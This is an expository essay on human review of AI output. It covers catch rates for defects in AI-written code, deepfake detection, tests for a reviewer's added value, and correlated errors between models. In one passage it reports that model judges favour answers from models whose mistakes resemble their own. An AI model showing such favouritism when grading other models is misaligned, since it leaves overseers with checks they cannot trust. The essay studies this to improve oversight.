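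If 50 of 1,000 stories sent to a magazine were AI-written, even a reader who often writes with AI would, at that group's average rates, wrongly flag 38 human writers while catching about 46 of the AI-written stories. The magazine could accept that if a flag led only to a request for earlier drafts, but not if it led straight to a rejection.

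## How well people catch defects in AI-written code

An engineer who catches 40% of the defects in code can be showing real skill, because pointing at lines at random would almost never find one. A change may run to hundreds of lines, and the engineer has to find the line that fails or notice that one is missing. A 50% catch rate therefore has no special meaning in code review, as it does for a bank employee who would be right half the time by guessing if half the faces they saw were fake.

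An engineer's final verdicts are no better than chance if they reject sound changes as often as faulty ones. To check for this, a company needs the engineer's catch rate on known faults and false-alarm rate on changes known to be sound.

Ordinary work seldom contains enough faults to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If 2% of changes are faulty, a sample of 100 contains about two faults, and a single miss moves the catch rate by 50 percentage points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes this point about automated graders. It also warns that a reviewer may seem ineffective because the review screen hides the evidence they need. A catch rate therefore describes the reviewer and their tools together.

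### A coding task with a yes-or-no answer

An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Language models can write assertions, and some researchers hope that engineers will check these instead of reading whole programs. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers can tell right assertions from wrong ones. In the study, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, saw a series of short functions, each with a model-written assertion that was equally likely to be right or wrong.

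The programmers rejected 49.0% of the wrong assertions and 26.1% of the correct ones. The gap between the two rates gives a d' of about 0.6, which is better than guessing and close to the students' 0.7 on manipulated videos.

Results varied a lot from one function to another. One function lists the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. Its wrong assertion fails when a list contains the same number twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw that assertion rejected it, and 8% of those who saw the correct one rejected it. For a function that matches brackets, programmers rejected both the wrong and the correct assertion 82% of the time. They did about as well as chance on both functions. On a third function, they rejected the wrong assertion 75% of the time and the correct one 18% of the time, a d' of 1.6. That wrong assertion left out a requirement in the documentation, so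 a programmer could find the fault by comparing the two point by point. About 14 people judged each assertion, so these figures are rough.

The programmers' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and neither experience nor skill in Python predicted who would be right. Even an accurate plain-language explanation of the assertion didn't help. Programmers given explanations that left out a condition were less accurate than those given exact explanations, and more confident than those given none.

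These results count against having people check specifications while machines check the code, because an assertion is a very small specification. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote these assertions, are old models. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be no easier to notice.

### Defects that pass the automated checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to an engineer's daily work. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35 each completed six short Python tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. The code had to pass automated checks before they could hand in each task, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

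Each participant worked under each of three conditions twice. In the first, the agent's code was correct. In the second, the code had a silent defect: it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. In the third, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, or 79%, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a company couldn't find the weak approvals by asking its engineers how sure they were.

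Time was a better sign of success, with participants spending 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they succeeded, they also spent more of the time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They didn't type or move the cursor any faster, so a manager who counted clicks and keystrokes would learn little about how well someone had reviewed the code.

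### Where the search breaks down

In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a club member's charges and refunds, but the code silently ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal the defect, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got towards a test like that.

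| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. Most failures came in the early stages. In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In five tasks, they had evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

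A reviewer only has to reject a faulty change, not repair it. The better estimate of the catch rate is therefore about 45%, which counts the 30 defects that people recognised and the two they fixed in other ways.

More skilled programmers did better. The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%, though the last figure comes from only 14 tasks. Kaufman and colleagues found no such effect of experience. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference, whereas the people who were best at recognising AI-written articles often used AI for their own writing.

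Fix rates varied even more by defect than by programmer. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest task, so a different set of six tasks could easily have produced an average of 20% or 60%.

### The effect of a recent failure

The catch rate also rose after participants got feedback. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks. After the researchers showed them their results, they fixed 51% in the last three. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap. Practice may have helped too.

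When a silent defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it 12 of 24 times (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it 1 of 11 times (9%). If this result holds up, it is a serious problem for ordinary review, where most changes are sound and reviewers are rarely reminded to be suspicious.

The evidence is thin, partly because the 11 tasks came from only six people. Overall, participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. That 40% works out to 14 fixes, but the two groups contain only 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

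The experiment as a whole also has limits. The tasks were student-level exercises, and one participant said they seemed too unimportant to check closely. Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze, and they checked code they had just requested rather than a colleague's change. Two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, which should have made people more suspicious than they would be at work.

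The paper's main text also gives no false-alarm rate, although a third of the tasks had correct code, so d' can't be calculated from its results. But the participants were plainly not guessing, since they found and repaired specific faults. Every silent defect had passed the automated checks, so each one they caught would otherwise have gone through. The checks were weak by design, though, and a good AI reviewer might have caught many of the same defects.

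### Review at a company that doubled its output

Laboratory tasks can't show what happens to review when AI multiplies the amount of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, who submitted 196,212 code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes per engineer within a year. Developers got AI coding tools with no spending limit.

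The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer made 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of code changes with | Before | By the end |
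|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Any AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

He and colleagues call a human review substantive if it includes a written comment. The typical reviewer kept writing about three such reviews a month, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Because the total number of changes tripled, the number with a substantive review still rose by roughly two thirds. The number with no human review rose about ninefold.

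Human review also slowed the work. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They drew 9% more human comments but needed no more rounds of revision. Late in the study, the company began letting some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval.

### What reverts can and can't show

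Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all changes, and a developer's own share of reverts didn't rise after they started using AI. If thinner review had let through many more serious defects, developers would probably have had to undo more changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

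Reverts don't capture every defect, which limits how far supporters of removal can treat this as a natural experiment in which a company halved the share of changes that got a substantive review and nothing broke. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. An undiscovered security hole causes no reverts, and neither does code that works but is hard to maintain. Once other code depends on a faulty change, writing a fix is often easier than reverting the change.

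If less thorough review let through ten more defects per 1,000 changes, and developers reverted one in ten of these, the revert rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while total changes per developer grew 1.8 times. The company's records don't show how many of the fixes repaired defects in new AI-written code and how many cleared up old problems that nobody had had time for.

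He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but say they can't rule out slower damage. Even a perfect measure of quality wouldn't have shown that human review was useless at this company, because people still reviewed two thirds of the changes and may have skipped the safest ones. AI reviewers took on more work at the same time, so they could have caught the defects that people no longer did. Nobody recorded which defects the human reviewers caught, or chose at random which changes they reviewed. Reviewers may also have approved some changes without comment because they read the code carefully and it had no defects.

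### Faster decisions in open-source projects

The largest study covers many more projects but measures quality even less directly. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed changes in 207 open-source projects. They compared the periods before a project used any AI reviewer, after it adopted language models that comment on code, and after it adopted agents that can also look through the project and run tools.

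In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, the time to a decision fell by 2.5 days per thousand lines of code, from 8.5 days. In projects that had used language models little and then adopted agents quickly, it fell by 4.5 days, from 10.4. Projects that had used language models heavily from the start saw no significant change. No way of combining people and AI consistently beat human-only review on both speed and quality.

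"Quality" here means the absence of six warning signs in the review process, such as a change of more than 500 lines, a missing description or a decision that takes more than two days. In the periods with AI reviewers, 69% to 76% of changes reviewed only by people had at least one warning sign, compared with 78% to 94% of changes reviewed with AI involved. Most of the difference comes from one sign, which is triggered when a single reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. A project that runs the same AI reviewer on everything will almost always trigger it. Relying on one reviewer may be a risk, since that reviewer's blind spots affect every change, but the result doesn't show that more defects got through.

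The study reveals more about what people do once an agent has reviewed a change. In the faster kinds of review, the agents took over the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases and posted a summary, and a person typically replied with one short comment. In one example, the person approved a bug fix, writing that they couldn't reproduce the bug but that the change looked "very reasonable", and the project accepted it.

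In popular open-source projects, agents alone review about 59% of the agent-written changes that get any recorded review, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026).

### How often AI still needs people at Google

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review the AI-written code. In October 2026, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, although AI completed 91.3% of them. The 88% figure is easy to mistake for evidence about such reviews, but it measures how often people were involved in the work.

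The remaining 12% counted as fully autonomous because they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction, as the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) explains in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). A change therefore counts as autonomous even if an engineer corrected the agent twice, but not if the engineer gave three trivial instructions. Whether or not a change counts as autonomous, it may or may not get a careful review at the end.

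The figure is still evidence against leaving people out altogether, because someone who sends an agent back to try again has usually judged its work inadequate. But they do this while the work is under way, when they know what they asked for and can see where the agent went wrong. A reviewer who first sees the code when it is finished has neither advantage and might catch far fewer defects.

### What review does besides finding defects

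Catch rates leave out much of what engineers get from reviewing each other's code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same team, compared comments by people and AI agents in 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the agents' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. People did this too, but also asked how the code worked, discussed how to test it and passed on knowledge about the project.

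Reviewing a colleague's change teaches an engineer how that part of the program works, so they can repair it if it fails while the colleague is on holiday. New employees learn the company's conventions from comments on their first few changes. Code review has these benefits even when it catches no defects, so a company that removed its reviewers because of a low catch rate could lose benefits it had never measured. StrongDM, whose engineers neither write nor review code, has given up this way of learning about its product.

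Reviewers have to read the code to learn from it. When an engineer approves a change after a glance at an agent's summary, the review still delays the change but spreads very little knowledge of the code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes with a written human comment fell by almost half, so engineers were probably learning less from each change even when someone still reviewed it.

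Engineers also don't need the power to block a change in order to share knowledge. They could read a selection of changes after the company has accepted them, from the parts of the program that most need a second person who understands them. They might put this reading off indefinitely if nothing depended on it. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would give them a reason to do it, since somebody on the team would have to explain the code at short notice.

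## Whether the reviewer adds anything to the machine's verdict

An engineer who catches fewer defects than an AI reviewer is still a useful second checker if they catch different ones. We should judge any reviewer by their added value, meaning what we learn about an item from their verdict when we already know the machine's. Average accuracy doesn't measure this, and a reviewer who is right only half the time can still add something.

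Suppose a detector does badly on videos filmed on old phones in poor light, which make up a tenth of all items. The reviewer is good at judging these videos but slightly worse than a coin toss on everything else.

| Items | Share of all items | Reviewer is right | Machine is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for the machine | 10% | 80% | 55% |
| All others | 90% | 46.7% | 97% |
| Total | 100% | 50% | 92.8% |

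The machine alone is right on 92.8% of items. If the organisation sends only the hard tenth to the reviewer and lets the machine decide the rest, accuracy rises to 95.3% and errors fall by about a third. An organisation that looked only at the bottom row would have removed the reviewer and lost the chance to prevent those errors.

The gain depends on recognising the hard items in advance. If the organisation sent the reviewer a random tenth of the items instead, accuracy would fall to 88.5%. Sending a hard item to the reviewer raises the chance of a correct verdict by 25 percentage points, but sending any other item lowers it by about 50. So at least two thirds of the items sent to the reviewer must be hard, or accuracy will fall.

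An accurate reviewer can also add nothing, if they just copy an accurate machine.

### A test for added value

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces ExpertTest, a statistical test of whether an expert uses information that an algorithm can't get from its own data. The test needs past cases with known outcomes.

1. Pair up cases that look the same to the algorithm, because they have the same recorded features or the same score.
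2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two verdicts.
3. Count the errors in this shuffled set of verdicts and compare the total with the expert's real one.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, for example 1,000.

If the expert knows nothing useful beyond the algorithm's inputs, swapping the expert's verdicts between two matching cases makes no difference to accuracy on average. The real verdicts should then be more accurate than only about half of the shuffled sets. If they are more accurate than nearly all of them, the expert can tell apart cases that are identical in the algorithm's inputs.

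Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score helps with this decision by combining nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure and pulse. Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was readmitted within 30 days of going home.

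The doctors and the score were about equally good at separating patients who needed admission from those who didn't. The doctors admitted 99% of the patients who needed it and 76% of those who didn't, which gives a d' of about 1.6. The score's d' is between 1.4 and 1.7, depending on the threshold. A simple rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was correct for 79% of patients, while the doctors were correct for only 55% because they were much more cautious. But the rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed admission.

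The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions created errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in two. It made no difference in the other 956, because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. None of the 1,000 random shuffles did as well as the doctors' real decisions. The doctors evidently knew something that the score left out. For example, the score doesn't record whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

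The effect is modest. Swapping every pair would have added 80 errors among 2,000 patients, or four percentage points. Some of the effect may be an artefact, because admission can affect the outcome. If a patient received treatment in hospital for bleeding that would have stopped by itself at home, the admission counts as correct. Alur and colleagues think this problem is limited, since a specialist rather than the emergency doctor decides on treatment, and the data include readmissions.

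A positive result also applies only to the algorithm's current data. If the hospital added patients' use of blood thinners to the score, the doctors might have less to contribute. A negative result would not mean that the hospital should automate the decision, as Alur and colleagues point out, because there can be other reasons to want a person.

The bank could pair applications that received the same score from its detector, then swap the employee's verdicts within each pair. If the employee is guessing, the swaps will remove errors about as often as they create them. Only pairs of one impostor and one honest applicant who received different verdicts would be useful for this test. Impostors are rare, so the bank would probably have to add known fakes to get enough of these pairs.

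### People and detectors on the same videos

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors. Half of the people judged videos from a standard benchmark, which mostly show well-lit faces looking at the camera. The other half judged home videos that volunteers had filmed on their own devices while drinking coffee or opening a cupboard. In both collections, half the videos were face swaps. Each person judged 60 videos, and about six people saw each one.

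The researchers also combined the judgments by formula, giving more weight to people and detectors that had done well on other videos. For the last row of the table, they averaged the two groups' verdicts.

| Who judged | Accuracy on benchmark videos | Accuracy on home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One detector, on average | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Group of people | 89.0% | 92.8% |
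| Group of detectors | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| Both groups combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

On the benchmark, people and detectors together did better than either group alone. On the home videos, individual detectors were close to chance, and adding the detectors to the group of people didn't make it any more accurate.

The combined group made no confident errors, which the researchers define as estimates more than 0.7 away from the truth on a scale from 0 (real) to 1 (fake). The group of people made such errors on 1.9% of benchmark videos and 1.0% of home videos. Averaging partly explains the difference, since the average of two estimates can be that far off only if their errors add up to more than 1.4.

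Postiglione and colleagues also found no video on which people and detectors were both confidently wrong. They conclude that the two groups' errors are independent, but this finding shows very little because confident errors were so rare. On the home videos, people made eight and detectors made seven. If these had been spread at random over the several hundred videos, the expected overlap would have been less than a tenth of one video.

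The kinds of mistakes that people and detectors made are better evidence that they have different weaknesses. On home videos, all eight of the people's confident errors were fakes they thought were real, while all seven of the detectors' confident errors were real videos they classified as fake.

These were research detectors trained on older deepfake collections, not on home videos. A detector trained on home videos might do much better, and people might then add less to its verdict. The result also depends on having about six people review each video, while most verification loops have one.

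### When the reviewer sees the machine's verdict first

In that study, people and detectors judged the videos separately and a formula combined the results. In many workplaces, the reviewer instead sees the machine's verdict before deciding, which often wastes what the reviewer knows.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. It measured differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

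Whether combining people with AI helped depended on which was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a gain of 0.46 when people were better, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. An organisation thinking of removing its reviewers is usually in the second situation. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses came in tasks where people had to make a decision, as reviewers do, while combinations did well at creating content. The paper adds that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

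Newer studies don't show that the problem has gone away. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same team that also covers generative AI, combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure averages 171 results, which vary so widely that it is a poor guide to any particular combination.

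Even with these losses, the people might have known things that the AI didn't. They could have lost more by wrongly overruling the AI than they gained by correcting it.

In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues with hundreds of professional radiologists, the AI tool alone outperformed about three quarters of them. Yet radiologists who could see its predictions did about as well on average as those who couldn't, as Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports. They took the predictions into account but gave them too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also overlooked that the predictions were based on much of the same evidence they had, and their performance got worse when the tool's predictions were uncertain.

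Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on a scan and correctly puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1. An AI gives the same odds based on the same shadow. If the radiologist treats the AI's odds as separate evidence and multiplies the two, the result is 16 to 1, which is too high because it counts the shadow twice.

### A model of when to combine and when to automate

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a mathematical model around this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. They define the value of a piece of information as the amount by which it would reduce expected losses if someone used it perfectly. The marginal value of the AI's information is then what it adds to the person's own:

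marginal value of the AI = value of both together − value of the person's information alone

The actual benefit of showing someone the AI's output is this marginal value minus a penalty for using it badly. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the person would decide better without the AI. Swapping the person and the AI in the formula gives the reviewer's added value.

A piece of information can have large marginal value even if it is useless by itself. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and treatment is justified only if the probability of disease is above 25%. A doctor's observation that multiplies the odds by 30 raises the probability to about 3%, which is too low to justify treatment. An independent signal of the same strength from an AI would also be insufficient by itself. Together they raise the probability to 47%, so the patient gets the treatment.

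The best arrangement in the model depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

| Overlap | Best arrangement as the AI improves |
|---|---|
| Low | A person with the AI's advice, then the AI alone |
| Intermediate | A person alone, then a person with the AI's advice, then the AI alone |
| High | A person alone, then the AI alone |

When the reviewer and the AI have much of the same information, the AI's advice never helps the reviewer enough to make up for the errors caused by counting that information twice. If the AI keeps improving and people never learn to use it better, the AI alone always ends up more accurate than a reviewer using its advice.

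Amin and colleagues assume that the reviewer combines their own verdict with the machine's. An organisation can avoid much of the penalty by recording the reviewer's verdict before showing them the machine's, and then combining the two by a fixed rule, such as voting weights estimated from past cases.

Moehring suggests automating the cases where the AI is confident and directing people's attention to the rest. Agarwal and colleagues later developed a method for dividing the work this way without modelling how people think. The method assumes that a person's chance of being right depends only on the probability the AI assigns to each answer. Amin and colleagues note that this assumption usually fails when the person and the AI rely on some of the same evidence.

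Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, who appeared with Moehring, adds that motivating reviewers gets more expensive as the AI improves. If careful checking almost never turns up an error, reviewers have little reason to check carefully. A reviewer can therefore add less value without having lost any skill.

### Finding the cases where people help

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried sending hard cases to people, using questions about science, long documents, factual claims and deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and a majority vote of ordinary people on 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between them, based on how confident each was, reached 69.3%.

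Part of the reason is that people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule would have been right on only about 78%. The larger problem was that the model's confidence didn't show which questions made up that 8.9%. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

The gain of 0.4 points is too small to distinguish from zero in this study. The participants were not experts, and GPT-5-mini is a small model that newer ones have overtaken. A stronger model would leave fewer errors for people to correct, while experts would correct more of them. Xu and colleagues did find signs that people and the model have different strengths. In one set of conversations, people detected attempts at manipulation while the model detected technical threats. The kind of case might therefore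 be a better guide than the model's confidence.

The reviewer's own confidence might help in some tasks. In the video study, people were much more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while the detectors' confidence hardly differed. But the programmers who checked assertions were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. A rule that relies on the reviewer's confidence also saves no labour, because the reviewer has to judge every item first.

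Experts and AI can do better together than either does alone, as Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Take the Wheel*. They held trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI teammates before giving its final one. The teams missed a correct AI suggestion in 3.9% of cases and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%.

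The organisers had written these questions so that neither people nor AI could easily answer them alone, which made it more likely that teams would help. Teams may have fewer chances to help with ordinary bank applications or code changes. When the people and the AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was again almost no help in predicting who was right. Teams were especially likely to go wrong when one of the two AI systems made the same mistake they had. They then rejected the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

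### Errors that coincide

That second wrong answer was convincing because the players took it as independent support. Ghanem proposes a way to measure how far failures overlap, which he calls the coincident-failure ratio. His version compares how often a checker misses a particular builder's flaws with how often it misses flaws from other sources. For two checkers, the equivalent is

coincident-failure ratio = share of items on which both fail ÷ (failure rate of the first × failure rate of the second)

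A ratio of 1 means the reviewer and the machine fail independently. A higher ratio means their errors are correlated, so a second check protects less than it seems to. A ratio below 1 means each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

In the worked example at the start of this section, the reviewer is wrong on 50% of items and the machine on 7.2%. If their errors were independent across all items, both would be wrong on 3.6% of them. If their errors are independent only within the hard items and within the rest, both are wrong on 2.3% of all items, with 0.9% coming from the hard items and 1.4% from the rest. That is about 0.65 times the rate under full independence.

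A ratio of 1 doesn't show that a reviewer is useful, though. A coin flip's errors are also independent of the machine's, so it has a ratio of 1 but adds no value. An organisation can use the ratio to identify a redundant second checker, but a useful checker also has to do better than guessing on at least some items.

Software gives an example of a high ratio. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated this with the 48 agent-written programs that Ghanem cites, running them on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The ratio is 3.7, though this is for the whole group of programs, not a pair.

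Many of the agents made the same geometry mistake. They needed the smallest circle that encloses three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Using agents from different companies or having them write in different programming languages didn't prevent this.

Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But some groups of three failed on as many as 419 inputs because at least two of their programs shared a mistake.

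### Whether a second machine can replace the reviewer

If a reviewer helps mainly by making different mistakes from the machine, a second machine might do the same for less money, but only if it doesn't share the first one's blind spots.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of 130 language models, allowing for the fact that accurate models often agree because both are right. Among models of similar ability, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, a second model will become less useful as a check just as errors become harder for people to find.

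Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama model, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Using a judge that didn't write the answer is therefore not enough to avoid favouritism.

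Adding more models brings less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, r, into a number of effective votes:

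effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two further sets of items, the best member beat the panel.

Kohli defined the right answer as the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so the models may sometimes have shared a defensible reading instead of a mistake. People's errors were also correlated, though apparently less than the models' errors were. People had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the set of items.

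A panel can still be worth having. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product data. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes but did better than every individual judge. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

People often use a model from another developer to seek independence, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) finds that this brings little. It tests how often two models both accept the same false claim, judging by their internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading this activity, pairs from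 different families did slightly worse.

The arithmetic explains why. If two checkers have miss rates p and q, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share of bad items that both miss is

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of bad items, and the correlation between their misses is 0.36. Both miss the same 9.8% of bad items. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one checker with one that misses only 10% lowers it to 6.3%. An organisation may therefore gain more from a more accurate second model than from one whose misses are less correlated with the first's.

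A model can sometimes find its own mistakes when asked to check its work. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave five models code they had written, containing security flaws that a mathematical solver had proved to be real. The models recognised 70 of the 89 faulty pieces of code (79%) as vulnerable. Six standard security tools together missed 88 of 90 flaws, even though they work quite differently from language models. Most of these flaws involved calculations with very large numbers, which the tools weren't designed to catch.

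Blain and Noiseux showed the models only faulty code, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. The models were older, and the company that ran the study selected the flaws with its own analysis software. The study also made no comparison with flaws in other people's code, so it doesn't establish whether the models were especially likely to miss flaws in their own.

A software company choosing between an engineer and a second model could run ExpertTest on both. It would take past code changes known to be faulty or sound, pair those that its first model had scored alike, and swap each candidate's verdicts within the pairs. The candidate whose swaps add more errors has verdicts that contain more information missing from the first model's scores.

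## Whether a failing reviewer can be made useful again

Any test of a reviewer measures how they perform under particular conditions, including the mix of items, the screen and the workload. If one of these is causing the failures, an organisation that removes the reviewer loses someone who could have done the job well under better conditions.

### When bad items are rare

People miss a larger share of bad items when bad items are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) recount the experiment in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

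People also miss rarer kinds of target more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. They don't seem to get worse at telling targets from other things. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between rare and common targets. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting one was 1.8 standard deviations higher on average, but d', which measures the ability to tell targets from other things, didn't change significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger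 shifts in the threshold, so the true shift may be smaller. Professional screeners and radiologists were apparently no less prone to the shift than novices.

A higher threshold isn't necessarily a mistake. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, a reviewer should flag an item only if

how much likelier the impression is from a bad item than from a good one > (good items ÷ bad items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

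If misses and false alarms are equally harmful and half the items are bad, the reviewer should flag anything that looks more like a bad item than a good one. If only 1% are bad, the reviewer should flag an item only when the impression it gives is at least 99 times as likely to come from a bad item as from a good one. Raising the threshold when bad items are rare therefore reduces the total number of errors. But if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, as it easily could with a bomb or a cancer, the reviewer should use the same threshold as when half the items were bad.

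Explaining the harm a miss can do may help reviewers miss less. Kunar and colleagues found that people without medical training missed fewer cancers in mammograms after reading about the medical importance of the task. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people searching for letters, but not those searching mammograms.

Telling reviewers after every item whether they were right can backfire. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more with such feedback, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes lower their threshold and put more items in the rare category. The magazine editor, who seldom learns whether a rejection was correct, might therefore come to suspect more human writers if AI-written submissions became rarer.

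### Seeded errors at airports

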